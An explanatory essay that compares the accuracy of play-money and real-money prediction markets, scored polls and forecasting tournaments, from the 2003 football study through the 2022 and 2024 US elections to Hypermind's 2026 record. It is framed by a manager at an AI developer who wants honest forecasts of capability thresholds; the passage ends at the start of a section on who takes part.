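# Play-Money and Real-Money Forecasting, and Honest Forecasts Inside AI Companies

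## How forecasts are collected, scored and rewarded

Judgmental forecasting means asking people how likely an event is, recording their answers as probabilities and checking them against what happens. Weather services have used it for rain, intelligence agencies for wars and elections, and companies for printer sales and project deadlines. Organizers have to decide how to collect forecasts, how to score them, and what forecasters gain or lose for good or bad ones. Economists have commonly believed that people forecast better when they risk their own money.

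Suppose a manager at an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) asks forty colleagues how likely it is that the model now in training will cross a capability threshold by the end of June. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the point where the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. The measures Anthropic attaches to that threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and published risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

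Measures like these take money and time, so the forty colleagues have something to gain or lose from their answers. An engineer whose launch would have to wait for the safeguards may believe the probability is 20% but say 5%. Someone on an understaffed security team may believe 20% but say 50%, and a new hire who has heard the research director say 10% may repeat that number. These people are responding to career incentives, which are gains or losses in pay, promotion, standing or job security that depend on what an employee forecasts. The manager wants a way of asking that gets them to report what they believe.

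### Markets, scored polls and tournaments

She could open a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose each contract pays $1 if the model crosses the threshold by 30 June, and the price is $0.30. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to make ten cents on every contract she buys, while one who believes it is 20% expects to make ten cents on every contract he sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, interpret a price of $0.30 as a probability of about 30%.

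How approximate is that? Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that nobody had shown why a price should equal a probability at all. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of how much each trader buys. If traders are cautious about risk in one standard way (each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them), a trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q* will want, at price *p*, this many contracts:

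*x* = *w* (*q* − *p*) / (*p* (1 − *p*))

A negative number means that she sells. When total buying equals total selling, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. For example, suppose two traders have $100 each, and the optimist puts the probability at 40% while the pessimist puts it at 20%. At $0.30 the optimist wants to buy about 48 contracts and the pessimist wants to sell about 48, so the price stays there. If the optimist has $300 instead, the price settles at $0.35.

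Manski had assumed that traders are indifferent to risk, so each bets everything whenever the price differs from her belief. At a price of one-third of a dollar, $100 buys 300 contracts, while a seller, who must cover a possible loss of 67 cents on each, can sell only 150 with the same money. The market then balances only when sellers outnumber buyers two to one. If two-thirds of the traders believed 5% and the rest believed 35%, the price would be about 33 cents although the average belief was 15%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as the extreme case. When traders were ordinarily cautious and their beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was typically within a point of the average belief. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out or the price was close to $0 or $1. The manager can read a price of 40 cents as an average belief of about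 40%, but should be warier of a price of 2 cents.

With only forty colleagues, she would also have a thin market, one with so few traders that a single person's trades can move the price. Organizers often add an automated market maker, a program that will always buy or sell, so nobody has to wait for a trading partner. The program adjusts its price by formula after each trade. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a widely used version with thin markets in mind.

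In a scored poll, each person states a probability, the organizer combines the answers by a formula, and each person gets a score for accuracy after the outcome. If one colleague says 40% and another says 10%, a plain average gives 25%. The formula can also give more weight to people with better records. Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist who ran such polls, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a record on about twenty questions was enough to start doing so. A poll gives the manager a probability from everyone who answered, while a market gives her one price and a list of trades, and she learns nothing about the beliefs of people who didn't trade. Traders must also judge how much to stake, which is a separate skill from judging how likely something is.

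Forecasters can copy each other in both markets and polls, since a trader sees the price and a poll may show the running average. Metaculus, a website that runs large public polls of this kind, partly prevents this by hiding the crowd's forecast for an opening period on many tournament questions, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Hiding earlier forecasts would also stop the new hire from repeating the director's 10%, provided the director hadn't mentioned it.

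A forecasting tournament is a contest over many questions in which the organizers rank forecasters, or whole methods, by score. A tournament can contain markets, polls or both. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the best-known one, which covered geopolitical questions and ran from 2011 to 2015 in four seasons of about nine months. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, picked out the top 2% of its forecasters each season and called them superforecasters. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers two of the seasons. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll, then ranked the traders by earnings and the poll forecasters by a measure called the Brier score.

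### Resolution, the Brier score and calibration

A forecast can be scored only after someone rules on how the question turned out. This ruling is called the question's resolution, and it should follow criteria that the organizer fixed in advance. Sports questions are easy to resolve. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on American football partly because the rulings are standard and objective. Other questions leave more room for interpretation. On Manifold, a public play-money site, the person who creates a market also resolves it and may use personal judgment. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases.

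The manager's question is hard to resolve. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and the company itself makes that determination. She would probably have to ask about a narrower event, such as whether the model will pass a named test by 30 June, and accept it as a stand-in for the one she cares about. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) lists this trade-off among the field's basic problems, because the outcomes of most interest are often impossible to write into a contract.

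The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all resolved questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier proposed the measure at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice these numbers. Atanasov and colleagues still use that older scale, so anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which scale each one uses.

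Calibration means that events happen about as often as a forecaster's stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A calibrated forecaster can still be almost useless. In a ten-day example, five days are cloudy and five are clear, and it rains on three of the cloudy days and none of the clear ones. Three forecasters give different probabilities of rain for these days.

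| Forecaster | Chance of rain stated for cloudy days | Chance of rain stated for clear days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% | 0% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

Ana forecasts the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, every day. It rained on three days in ten, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. Ben is just as well calibrated and far more useful. Cleo is badly overconfident about cloudy days but still scores slightly better than Ana because she tells the two kinds of day apart. The Brier score measures both calibration and this ability to tell days apart. Brier gave an example of ten actual rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions. They scored 0.19 on his scale, better than the 0.42 for saying 30% every time. He added that a good match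 between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

Good calibration can hide uninformative forecasts, and this problem is worse for rare events. Suppose an analyst at an AI developer gives each of forty capability thresholds a 5% chance of being reached, and two are reached. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help her manager tell which two to prepare for.

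Metaculus scores its users by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It rescales the result so that 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecaster who says 80% gains 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects to score best by stating the probability they believe.

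### From cash at risk to reputation

Stakes vary, and in some markets people can lose their own money. On TradeSports, an exchange based in Ireland, traders deposited money, typically from a credit card, and bought contracts on events such as football games. In the autumn of 2003, the average professional football game there drew $7,530 in trades. Its much larger successors, Polymarket and Kalshi, now handle billions of dollars a month, though sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to an article in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus. Real-money stakes can also be small. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university project on elections, agreed to a limit of $500 per trader in return for the US regulator's tolerance.

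NewsFutures used play money, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found it about as accurate as TradeSports. Registration was free, and traders could not lose real money. New traders received a modest sum in the site's currency, as did anyone whose holdings fell too low. At the end of each month, the richest players could bid their winnings in auctions for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Hypermind, a later exchange, also combines play money with prizes.

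Manifold offers no prizes. Every user starts with 1,000 units of a currency called mana, which users can't exchange for cash, and the site describes its traders as competing for prestige and a sense of progress. Manifold also sells extra mana, so users can spend real money there but can't get it back.

Metaculus has no currency. Forecasters collect points and appear on public leaderboards, and under the rules in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* only the top 1% receive gold medals. Forecasters therefore have a reputation stake, meaning they gain or lose standing, with little or no money attached. Metaculus also runs tournaments with prize pools and pays out cash by total score. These contests are closer to NewsFutures than to Metaculus' everyday leaderboards.

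### What an incentive has to do

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues wrote that a prediction market rewards people for revealing what they truly believe, rewards them for finding information, and combines their opinions. The stake affects all three tasks, and a stake that works well for one may work badly for another.

Cash has an obvious advantage in getting people to search for information. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point to the number of analysts on Wall Street. Prizes and bragging rights can also motivate research, and some forecasters are curious anyway, like football fans who study the teams unpaid. The manager's colleagues already hold much of the relevant knowledge, but one of them still has to spend an afternoon reading another team's evaluation results, and somebody has to give them a reason to do it.

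People will probably bet more on the questions they feel surer about, which helps if their confidence is justified. But a cash market also gives more weight to the opinions of people with more cash, who may simply have inherited it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argue that the only way to grow rich in a play-money market is to predict accurately over time, so the best forecasters end up with the most currency. On NewsFutures, which Servan-Schreiber co-founded, some skilled players had built up as much as 20,000 times their starting allowance. The argument depends on how a site hands out its currency. Manifold gives users 1,000 mana for recruiting a friend, as much as their whole starting balance, and also sells mana, so wealth there is a less reliable sign of skill. A scored poll avoids this problem because the organizer chooses how much weight each forecaster gets.

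The manager should worry most about truthful revelation, which means getting forecasters to report what they believe. Economists distrust cheap talk, statements that cost the speaker nothing when they turn out false. A cash stake makes a false forecast costly, but the speaker may be willing to bear the loss. In *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz model a trader who gains from moving the price and so trades as if she held another belief. The distortion equals the amount by which one more contract moves the price, multiplied by what each unit of movement is worth to her. Suppose each contract the engineer sells lowers the price by a tenth of a cent, and each cent off the price is worth $1 to her because it makes an on-time launch likelier. Her distortion is then ten cents a contract, so she believes 20% but knowingly trades as if she believed 10%, with her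 own money at stake. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues remark that football gives forecasters little reason to misreport their views, except perhaps when they support one of the teams, but most forecasters in the manager's office have a similar interest in the outcome.

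## Direct comparisons of real-money and play-money markets

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, backed a plan for a prediction market on events in the Middle East. Opponents in Congress attacked the idea of letting people bet on national security, and defenders, including the economist Justin Wolfers, answered that such a market needed real money to forecast well. In a July 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money site NewsFutures in 2003, recalls challenging Wolfers on a Washington Post forum to bet on that claim. The two tested it with David Pennock of Yahoo and Brian Galebach, who organized online forecasting contests.

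### The 2003 football season

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues followed 208 professional football games between 4 September and 8 December 2003. For each game they recorded the last price before noon on game day on both NewsFutures and the real-money exchange TradeSports. The traders did not know that anyone was recording prices. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, and the researchers estimated from the sums staked that TradeSports drew a similar number. They also entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, an online contest with 1,947 human entrants, who stated a probability for every game and earned points by a formula equivalent to the Brier score.

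| Measure | TradeSports (cash) | NewsFutures (play money) | Average of human entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won by the favorite | 135 of 208 | 139 of 208 | – |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2190 | 0.2189 | 0.2267 |
| Contest rank after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th | 39th |

By the end of the 21-week season, NewsFutures ranked 6th and TradeSports 8th. They performed almost equally well, and both did far better than a typical football fan.

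The real-money market's mean absolute error, which is the price of the losing team averaged over all games, was 0.003 higher than the play-money market's. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues report a standard error of 0.016 for that difference. A true difference usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so on this figure cash could have made the forecasts better or worse by about 0.03, and the experiment would rule out very little.

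The figure of 0.016 is too large, though. It equals √(0.011² + 0.012²), the formula for two unrelated samples, but these two markets priced the same games. When an underdog won, both markets scored worse, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared error. The remaining difference depends on how far apart the two prices were. They differed by 3.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the typical gap (the root mean square) was √(3.4² + 2.8²), or 4.4 points. Dividing by √208 gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, or 0.003. On that basis, play money's true advantage was between −0.003 and 0.009.

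A shuffling test in the same paper supports the smaller standard error. The researchers randomly swapped the two markets' forecasts 10,000 times, and the real difference was larger than the shuffled one in 62% of trials. If the standard error were 0.016, a difference of 0.003 would have been larger than the shuffled one in only about 15% of trials.

Mean absolute error is also a poor measure because it is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks a team has a 66% chance of winning minimizes their expected error by saying 100%. NewsFutures' prices were slightly more extreme than TradeSports' (its favorites averaged 65.6 against 65.1), which accounts for about half of the 0.003 gap in mean absolute error. On the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, the two markets differed by 0.00004, with a paired standard error of about 0.003, so a true gap of more than about 0.006 either way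 is unlikely. Both markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.031. Real money could still have raised or lowered that advantage by about a fifth.

The experiment also had little power, meaning little chance of detecting a difference that really existed. Suppose that TradeSports' prices had been exactly the right probabilities and NewsFutures' had missed them by the typical 4.4 points. A price that misses the true probability *q* by an amount *e* has a Brier score that is worse by *e*² on average. This penalty varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 2*e*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs an average penalty 2.8 times its standard error, which works out at

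number of questions ≈ 31 × *q*(1 − *q*) / *e*²

For these football games *q*(1 − *q*) averaged about 0.22, so the researchers would have needed about 3,500 games, or nearly fourteen regular seasons. With 208 they had about a 10% chance, so a statistical tie was likely whether or not cash helped.

The similar prices are therefore better evidence of parity than the tied scores. Anyone who read NewsFutures instead of TradeSports all season would have seen prices about three points from TradeSports', a difference that rarely matters to a decision.

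The researchers also tried to predict the winner from both prices together. The best fit gave TradeSports a weight of 0.50 and NewsFutures 0.51, and they concluded that the two were equally accurate. But the standard errors on those weights were 0.75 and 0.72. The prices moved together so closely that putting all the weight on either market would have fit the data almost as well. A hypothetical trading test gave TradeSports a slight edge. Trading one contract per game at TradeSports' price, on whichever side NewsFutures' price favored, would have earned 4.8%. Trading at NewsFutures' price, on whichever side TradeSports' price favored, would have earned 8.0%. Since both strategies would have made money, the best forecast probably lay between the two prices.

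Another drawback of football as a test is that NewsFutures traders could look up bookmakers' odds, or TradeSports' own prices, before they traded. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argue that traders did not simply align prices with public odds, because the two markets' prices differed. Those gaps rule out exact copying, but a trader who started from the odds and adjusted them a little would produce gaps of about this size.

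The same doubt applies to a comparison from the 2006 soccer World Cup. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Forecast Accuracy of Play-Money Prediction Markets*, Slamka, Luckner and colleagues (2008) ran a play-money exchange with more than 1,500 registered traders and compared its forecasts with the odds of two German bookmakers. Traders could not lose money, but the top 100 entered a lottery for investment fund shares worth up to €3,000. The exchange was about as accurate as the bookmakers, who stood to lose heavily from bad odds, and clearly more accurate than forecasts from the official world ranking. But the bookmakers published their odds before each match, so traders could have relied on those odds.

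### Stocks, films and matched contracts

*Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate than play-money markets for non-sports events. Its method resembles a sequential probability ratio test. For each event, such a test divides the probability one market gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave. If an event happens after the real-money market priced it at 60% and the play-money market at 50%, the ratio is 1.2 to 1 in favor of real money. The test multiplies the ratios from successive events and stops when the product passes a limit fixed in advance.

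In *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2008), Gruca, Berg and Cipriano set out to check this result and describe where it came from. Real-money markets were better than play-money markets at predicting whether the Dow Jones index would rise or fall on a given day. They also did better on a small mixed set that included tennis matches, golf and political events, but no better on baseball, basketball or hockey. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that play-money traders keep up on team sports because they can consult bookmakers' odds. But bookmakers also take bets on tennis and golf, so this explanation fits the mixed set poorly. That set is also small enough for a few surprises to change which kind of market did better.

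Films offered a cleaner test outside sports. The Hollywood Stock Exchange is a play-money game with more than 1.5 million registered players, and the Iowa Electronic Markets ran small real-money markets on some of the same films. Gruca and colleagues compared the two markets' prices for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, using prices from the night before each film opened.

A Hollywood Stock Exchange price of 75 is a forecast of $75 million in US ticket sales over the first four weekends. Iowa sold four to six contracts per film, each paying $1 if sales over four weeks fell in a given range, so the researchers had to infer a forecast from the prices. They assumed that traders' forecasts followed a bell curve and searched for the curve that best fit the prices. For the James Bond film *Die Another Day*, the contract for sales above $120 million cost 49 cents, and the best-fitting curve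 centered on about $120 million. The Hollywood Stock Exchange forecast was $127 million, and actual sales were $134 million.

Gruca and colleagues measured error as the gap between forecast and result divided by the average of the two. The error averaged 0.31 for play money and 0.41 for real money. This difference in play money's favor fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

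Two films produced about two-thirds of the gap. Iowa's traders badly overestimated *Tears of the Sun*. The contract for more than $60 million traded at 87 cents, but the film took $41 million. Their forecast for *The Fountain* was even further off in relative terms. Without those two films, the averages are 0.29 and 0.33. Play money was closer on 11 of the 19 films, real money was closer on 6, and they tied on 2. On picking the correct range, Iowa was right ten times and the Hollywood Stock Exchange nine.

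In nine of the Iowa markets, all the traders were business students whose instructors had given them accounts of $5 or $10 and required at least two trades as coursework. Gruca and colleagues warn that people take more risks with money they have been given ("house money"). Iowa also admitted only people with a university affiliation, so a studio insider could not have traded. Their result is good evidence that giving traders small cash stakes does not improve forecasts, but weak evidence about traders who risk their own savings. They note that a company running an internal market would probably also supply the stakes. They also checked 568 films from 1999 to 2002 and found no significant improvement in the Hollywood Stock Exchange's accuracy as good forecasters accumulated its currency.

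All these comparisons are between different sites, so differences in users, fees or wording could hide an effect of money or be mistaken for one. *Real-Money vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy in Online Prediction Markets* (Deimer and Poblete, 2010) avoided this problem by analyzing 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, a New Zealand exchange that ran real-money and play-money contracts on the same site. Across all contracts, play money was slightly more accurate, but not significantly. When only contracts on the same events were compared, real money was significantly more accurate.

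The reversal between the pooled and matched results shows how much the mix of questions matters. If iPredict's play-money contracts covered easier questions, play money would look better in the pooled figures even if it forecast worse. Matching the events removes that advantage, so this is the best design of the older studies, and its matched comparison favors real money. The number of matched contracts matters far more than the number of trades, because all trades on a contract share one outcome. Ten thousand trades on one election are closer to one observation than to ten thousand.

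### The elections of 2022 and 2024

Two US elections have since let bloggers and economists score play-money and real-money sites on the same events. *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, by the blogger firstsigma, compared forecasts from the evening before the 2022 midterms on ten questions, which covered control of the Senate and the House, six Senate races and two governorships. Metaculus, the scored poll, had the best logarithmic score, followed by FiveThirtyEight, a statistical model built on opinion polls, and then play-money Manifold. Polymarket and PredictIt, where traders bet cash, ranked below all three.

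A second blog post, arpitrage's *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election*, used Brier scores to compare forecasts of eight Senate races and control of the Senate. Metaculus was again far ahead, Manifold was slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight, and PredictIt was behind both. This adds little to the first comparison, since both scored the same election.

Races in the same election are also not independent tests, because polls that understate one party's support in Ohio probably do so in Wisconsin too. In 2022 real-money traders expected a Republican wave that never came, and this mistake affected all their prices. The Republicans' chance of winning the Senate was 46% on Metaculus and 58% on Manifold. From the ratios that firstsigma reports, it was about 66% on Polymarket and 70% on PredictIt. The Democrats kept the Senate. firstsigma estimated that a reader who had trusted the five forecasters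 equally should afterwards have trusted Metaculus 39% more than the average, Manifold 8% more and Polymarket 13% less, but thought it would take ten to fifty similar results to establish a difference.

Manifold's good result also owed a lot to one person. firstsigma, one of the site's largest traders, held by far the biggest position on the Democrats winning the Senate and had moved Manifold's price toward FiveThirtyEight's forecast by betting that its model was right. Manifold also hosted a separate tournament market, with the same software, a similar crowd and its own play currency. That market put the Republicans' chance of taking the Senate at 74% and had the worst score in the comparison. The two play-money markets were 16 points apart, about twice the gap between Manifold and Polymarket, so who was trading mattered more than whether they used real money.

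Two years later the real-money markets did better. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Manifold, Metaculus and the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning at about 50%, while Polymarket and the other real-money markets put it at about 60%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. Trump won, so a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 and one of 50% scores 0.25, which looks like a large difference.

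Trump's win is very little evidence for Polymarket over Metaculus. The blog's author had been 90% sure that Metaculus had the better number. The win had a 50% chance if Metaculus was right and a 60% chance if Polymarket was, so the author's confidence in Metaculus should fall only to 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 88%.

Benjamin Shindel, a Manifold user, set up a question there on whether the site would beat Polymarket over the whole 2024 campaign. He planned to include forecasts of the primaries, the choice of running mates and Joe Biden's possible withdrawal, each at several dates. After the vote he wrote that Polymarket looked increasingly likely to win the comparison, because its odds had been higher for Trump in basically every swing state and for Republicans in the Senate races. This provisional verdict depends heavily on one national result counted many times, as in 2022,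 though the questions about running mates and withdrawal would have reduced that problem.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) has the most detailed scores for 2024, but only for real-money sites, polling models and bookmakers. It averages daily Brier scores on the presidential race from 7 October to 5 November. Polymarket scored 0.166, Kalshi 0.185 and PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, 0.219. The polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as forecasting 50% every day.

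Crane and Strumpf, who got much of their data from Kalshi, argue that accuracy rises when profit-seeking traders can stake enough to set the price. The order of the scores fits that view, but with a single outcome the best score goes to whichever market gave the winner the highest probability. Trump's average price was about 59% on Polymarket, 57% on Kalshi and 53% on PredictIt. In Crane and Strumpf's results for House races, FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi by 0.192 to 0.241 on 24 districts where Kalshi's contracts drew only $236,000 in total. Those contracts traded for just six days, and they concede that they cannot tell whether thin trading or a bad week explains the result.

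Averaged over the two elections, Manifold's Brier score was 0.29 and Polymarket's was 0.30. Manifold was more accurate on Senate control in 2022, scoring 0.34 to Polymarket's about 0.44, but less accurate on the presidency in 2024, scoring about 0.25 to Polymarket's about 0.16.

### Hypermind against Polymarket and Kalshi

Hypermind, which mostly covers politics and economics, has a longer record. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, scored 1,141 Hypermind markets, with about 981,000 trades between May 2014 and July 2026. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and gets no refills, so poor forecasters lose influence. The best traders share a few thousand euros in prizes each year, which came to €72,000 on these markets over the twelve years.

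For the rival sites he used Brier.fyi, an independent open-source project that matches markets on the same events across forecasting platforms. It had found 259 markets on Polymarket and 183 on Kalshi with close counterparts on other platforms, and scored each at the midpoint of its life. Hypermind scored 0.119 on its own markets, against 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi.

Some topics are harder to forecast than others, and the sites cover different ones. Sports was the worst category for both real-money sites (Kalshi scored 0.336 there, worse than saying 50% every time), and Hypermind has few sports markets. Servan-Schreiber therefore recalculated the rivals' scores as if they had Hypermind's mix of topics. For Polymarket, the two largest topics contribute

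0.70 × 0.163 (elections and geopolitics) + 0.21 × 0.125 (economy) ≈ 0.140

and the small categories bring the total to 0.155. Kalshi's total falls to 0.151.

Hypermind still comes out ahead after the reweighting, but the recalculated totals depend on very small samples. Economic questions make up 21% of each total, and only about 18 Polymarket markets and 13 Kalshi markets fall in that category. If one of those Kalshi markets had given a 10% chance to an event that happened instead of one that didn't, its Brier score would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01. That would have raised Kalshi's economic average by about 0.06 and its total by about 0.013, which is more than a third of the gap between Kalshi and Hypermind.

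Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, so he has an interest in the result, but he has published the trade data so others can check his figures. He concludes only that the three sites are in the same range. He acknowledges that the questions were not identical. Brier.fyi matched Polymarket's and Kalshi's markets to counterparts on various platforms, not to Hypermind's own list, and even within one topic a question about next month's inflation differs from one about a recession in three years. He writes that a conclusive test would need prices taken at the same moments on questions with the same wording.

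Hypermind's score also benefits from the way he handled its 447 markets with three or more possible outcomes. To compare them with yes-or-no markets, he scored each outcome as a separate question, such as "Will candidate A win?" and "Will candidate B win?" This lowers the average score because it adds many easy questions about who will not win. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a five-candidate election and gives each candidate 20%. The forecast for the winner scores 0.64 and the forecasts for the four losers score 0.04 each, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster who knows nothing about a two-candidate race and gives each candidate 50% scores 0.25.

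This probably does not explain the whole gap. Hypermind's 694 two-outcome markets need no such splitting, and Servan-Schreiber gives their score as 0.249 on Brier's original scale, or about 0.125 on the scale used here, which is still better than 0.151. But that figure averages every day a market was open, including the last days, when the answer is often plain, while the rivals' scores come from the midpoint. The data are better evidence of rough parity than of a lead for play money.

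He also compares calibration, where the samples are much larger. Prices differed from observed frequencies by an average of 1.8 points at Hypermind, 2.0 at Polymarket and 1.6 at Kalshi. However, 305,064 of Kalshi's 347,373 markets had midpoint prices between 45% and 50%, mostly short-term contracts close to a coin toss. The calibration figures show that events priced at 70% in a play-money market can happen about 70% of the time, but, as with Ana's rain forecasts, they don't show which site is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

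Schwarz, the former chief technology officer of Metaculus, found in 2026 that too few questions overlap between the large platforms to rank them. Under the formula from the football season, a researcher would need about 500 matched questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a site whose prices were exactly right and one whose prices were ten points off on a typical question. The questions would also have to be independent, so fifty states in one presidential election would not count as fifty questions. Brier.fyi's 259 Polymarket matches are spread over several platforms, so Polymarket shares fewer than 259 with any one of them.

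### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Stakes compared | Topic | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | Cash on TradeSports; play money with small prizes on NewsFutures | American football, 2003 | 208 games | Brier score of 0.219 for both | About a 10% chance of detecting a plausible gap; public odds available |
| Rosenbloom and Notz | Cash; play money | Team sports, the Dow Jones index, mixed events | Small for the mixed events | Real money better outside team sports; no difference within them | A few results could tip the mixed set |
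| Slamka and colleagues | Bookmakers' own money; play money with a prize lottery | Soccer World Cup, 2006 | One tournament | About equal | Traders could see the bookmakers' odds |
| Gruca and colleagues | Small cash accounts at Iowa; play money on the Hollywood Stock Exchange | Film ticket sales, 1998–2007 | 19 films | Error 0.41 for cash, 0.31 for play money; not significant | Students often traded with money given to them; two films drive the gap |
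| Deimer and Poblete | Cash and play money on one site, iPredict | Various events | 44,169 trading observations | Real money better on the same events | Trades on one contract share one outcome |
| firstsigma and arpitrage | Cash; play money; reputation | US midterms, 2022 | Ten questions and nine questions | Manifold ahead of the real-money markets; Metaculus best | Close to a single data point; one trader moved Manifold's price |
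| Astral Codex Ten and Shindel on Manifold | Cash; play money; reputation | US election, 2024 | Mainly one national result | Polymarket ahead of Manifold | Close to a single data point; Shindel's verdict was provisional |
| Servan-Schreiber | Cash on Polymarket and Kalshi; play money with prizes on Hypermind | Mostly politics and economics, 2014–2026 | 1,141 Hypermind, 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets | Brier score 0.119 for Hypermind, 0.155 and 0.151 for the others after reweighting | Questions not identical; splitting of many-outcome markets; author runs Hypermind |

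## Why cash stakes help less than expected

Cash made little difference in most of these comparisons. The largest recent study of calibration, which Tabarrok (2026) describes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is consistent with this. Across about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, apart from consistent errors in some areas.

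Economists had good reasons to expect cash stakes to help more than they do. Cash rewards research well, but it keeps out fewer uninformed guessers than one might expect. The size of a stake also affects how far an opinion moves the price, so cash gives extra weight to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

### Paying for research

Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, modeled traders deciding whether to do research. Each trader starts with an opinion and a sum of money. She can put in effort to get a clue that points to the right answer more than half the time, and more effort makes the clue more reliable. She then revises her opinion and bets all her money on the side that looks underpriced.

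Suppose the price is 50 cents and a trader with $100 thinks the event is 50% likely. Without research, she expects to make nothing. If an afternoon of reading would point her to the right side 70% of the time, she could buy 200 contracts on that side and expect to collect $140, a profit of $40. The same afternoon would be worth $4 if she had $10 to bet and $4,000 if she had $10,000.

Now suppose she starts out believing 90%. Even if the research pointed against the event, her belief would fall only to 79%, and she would still buy at 50 cents. The research can't change her bet, so it is worth nothing to her.

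Siemroth concludes that traders have the strongest reason to do research if they are rich or if their opinions are close to the price. Rich traders also move the price most, so a few of them can pull it toward the truth. In Siemroth's numerical example, the price ended up about 10 percentage points closer to the outcome, on average, than in a model like Manski's, where traders bet on their initial beliefs. The argument fails if the richest traders also start with the worst opinions.

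This is a case for large rewards, which a sponsor can offer without anyone risking a loss. The economist Scott Sumner made this point on Econlib in 2017 by comparing two markets that each pay $10,000 for a correct forecast. People bet $5,000 to enter the first and nothing to enter the second. In both, a correct forecast leaves them $10,000 better off than a wrong one. Sumner allowed that people may work harder to avoid losing $5,000 than to win it, which would favor the market with the bet.

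Many of the real-money markets behind the method's reputation also offered modest rewards. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accuracy comes from sites such as the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which limited each trader to a few thousand dollars or less per market. Even so, Iowa's prices were closer to the final result than opinion polls were in 74% of 964 comparisons, according to a study cited in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). Under the assumptions of the example above, a trader at Iowa's $500 limit would expect to gain $200 from her afternoon of reading, which is decent pay for an afternoon but too little for a month of work.

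Some play-money sites pay far less and still do well. Hypermind's €72,000 in prizes over 1,141 markets comes to about €63 per market, shared among the winners. Its traders must be motivated mainly by pride or interest, or else be using information that other people paid for.

Low rewards may let pricing errors last longer. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of Manifold, cites an experiment in which randomly placed trades moved prices on the site for weeks, and moved them more in markets with fewer traders. To correct such an error, a trader has to notice it and think the profit is worth the trouble. The experiment had no real-money arm, so it can't show whether cash would have corrected the prices faster.

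### Who takes part

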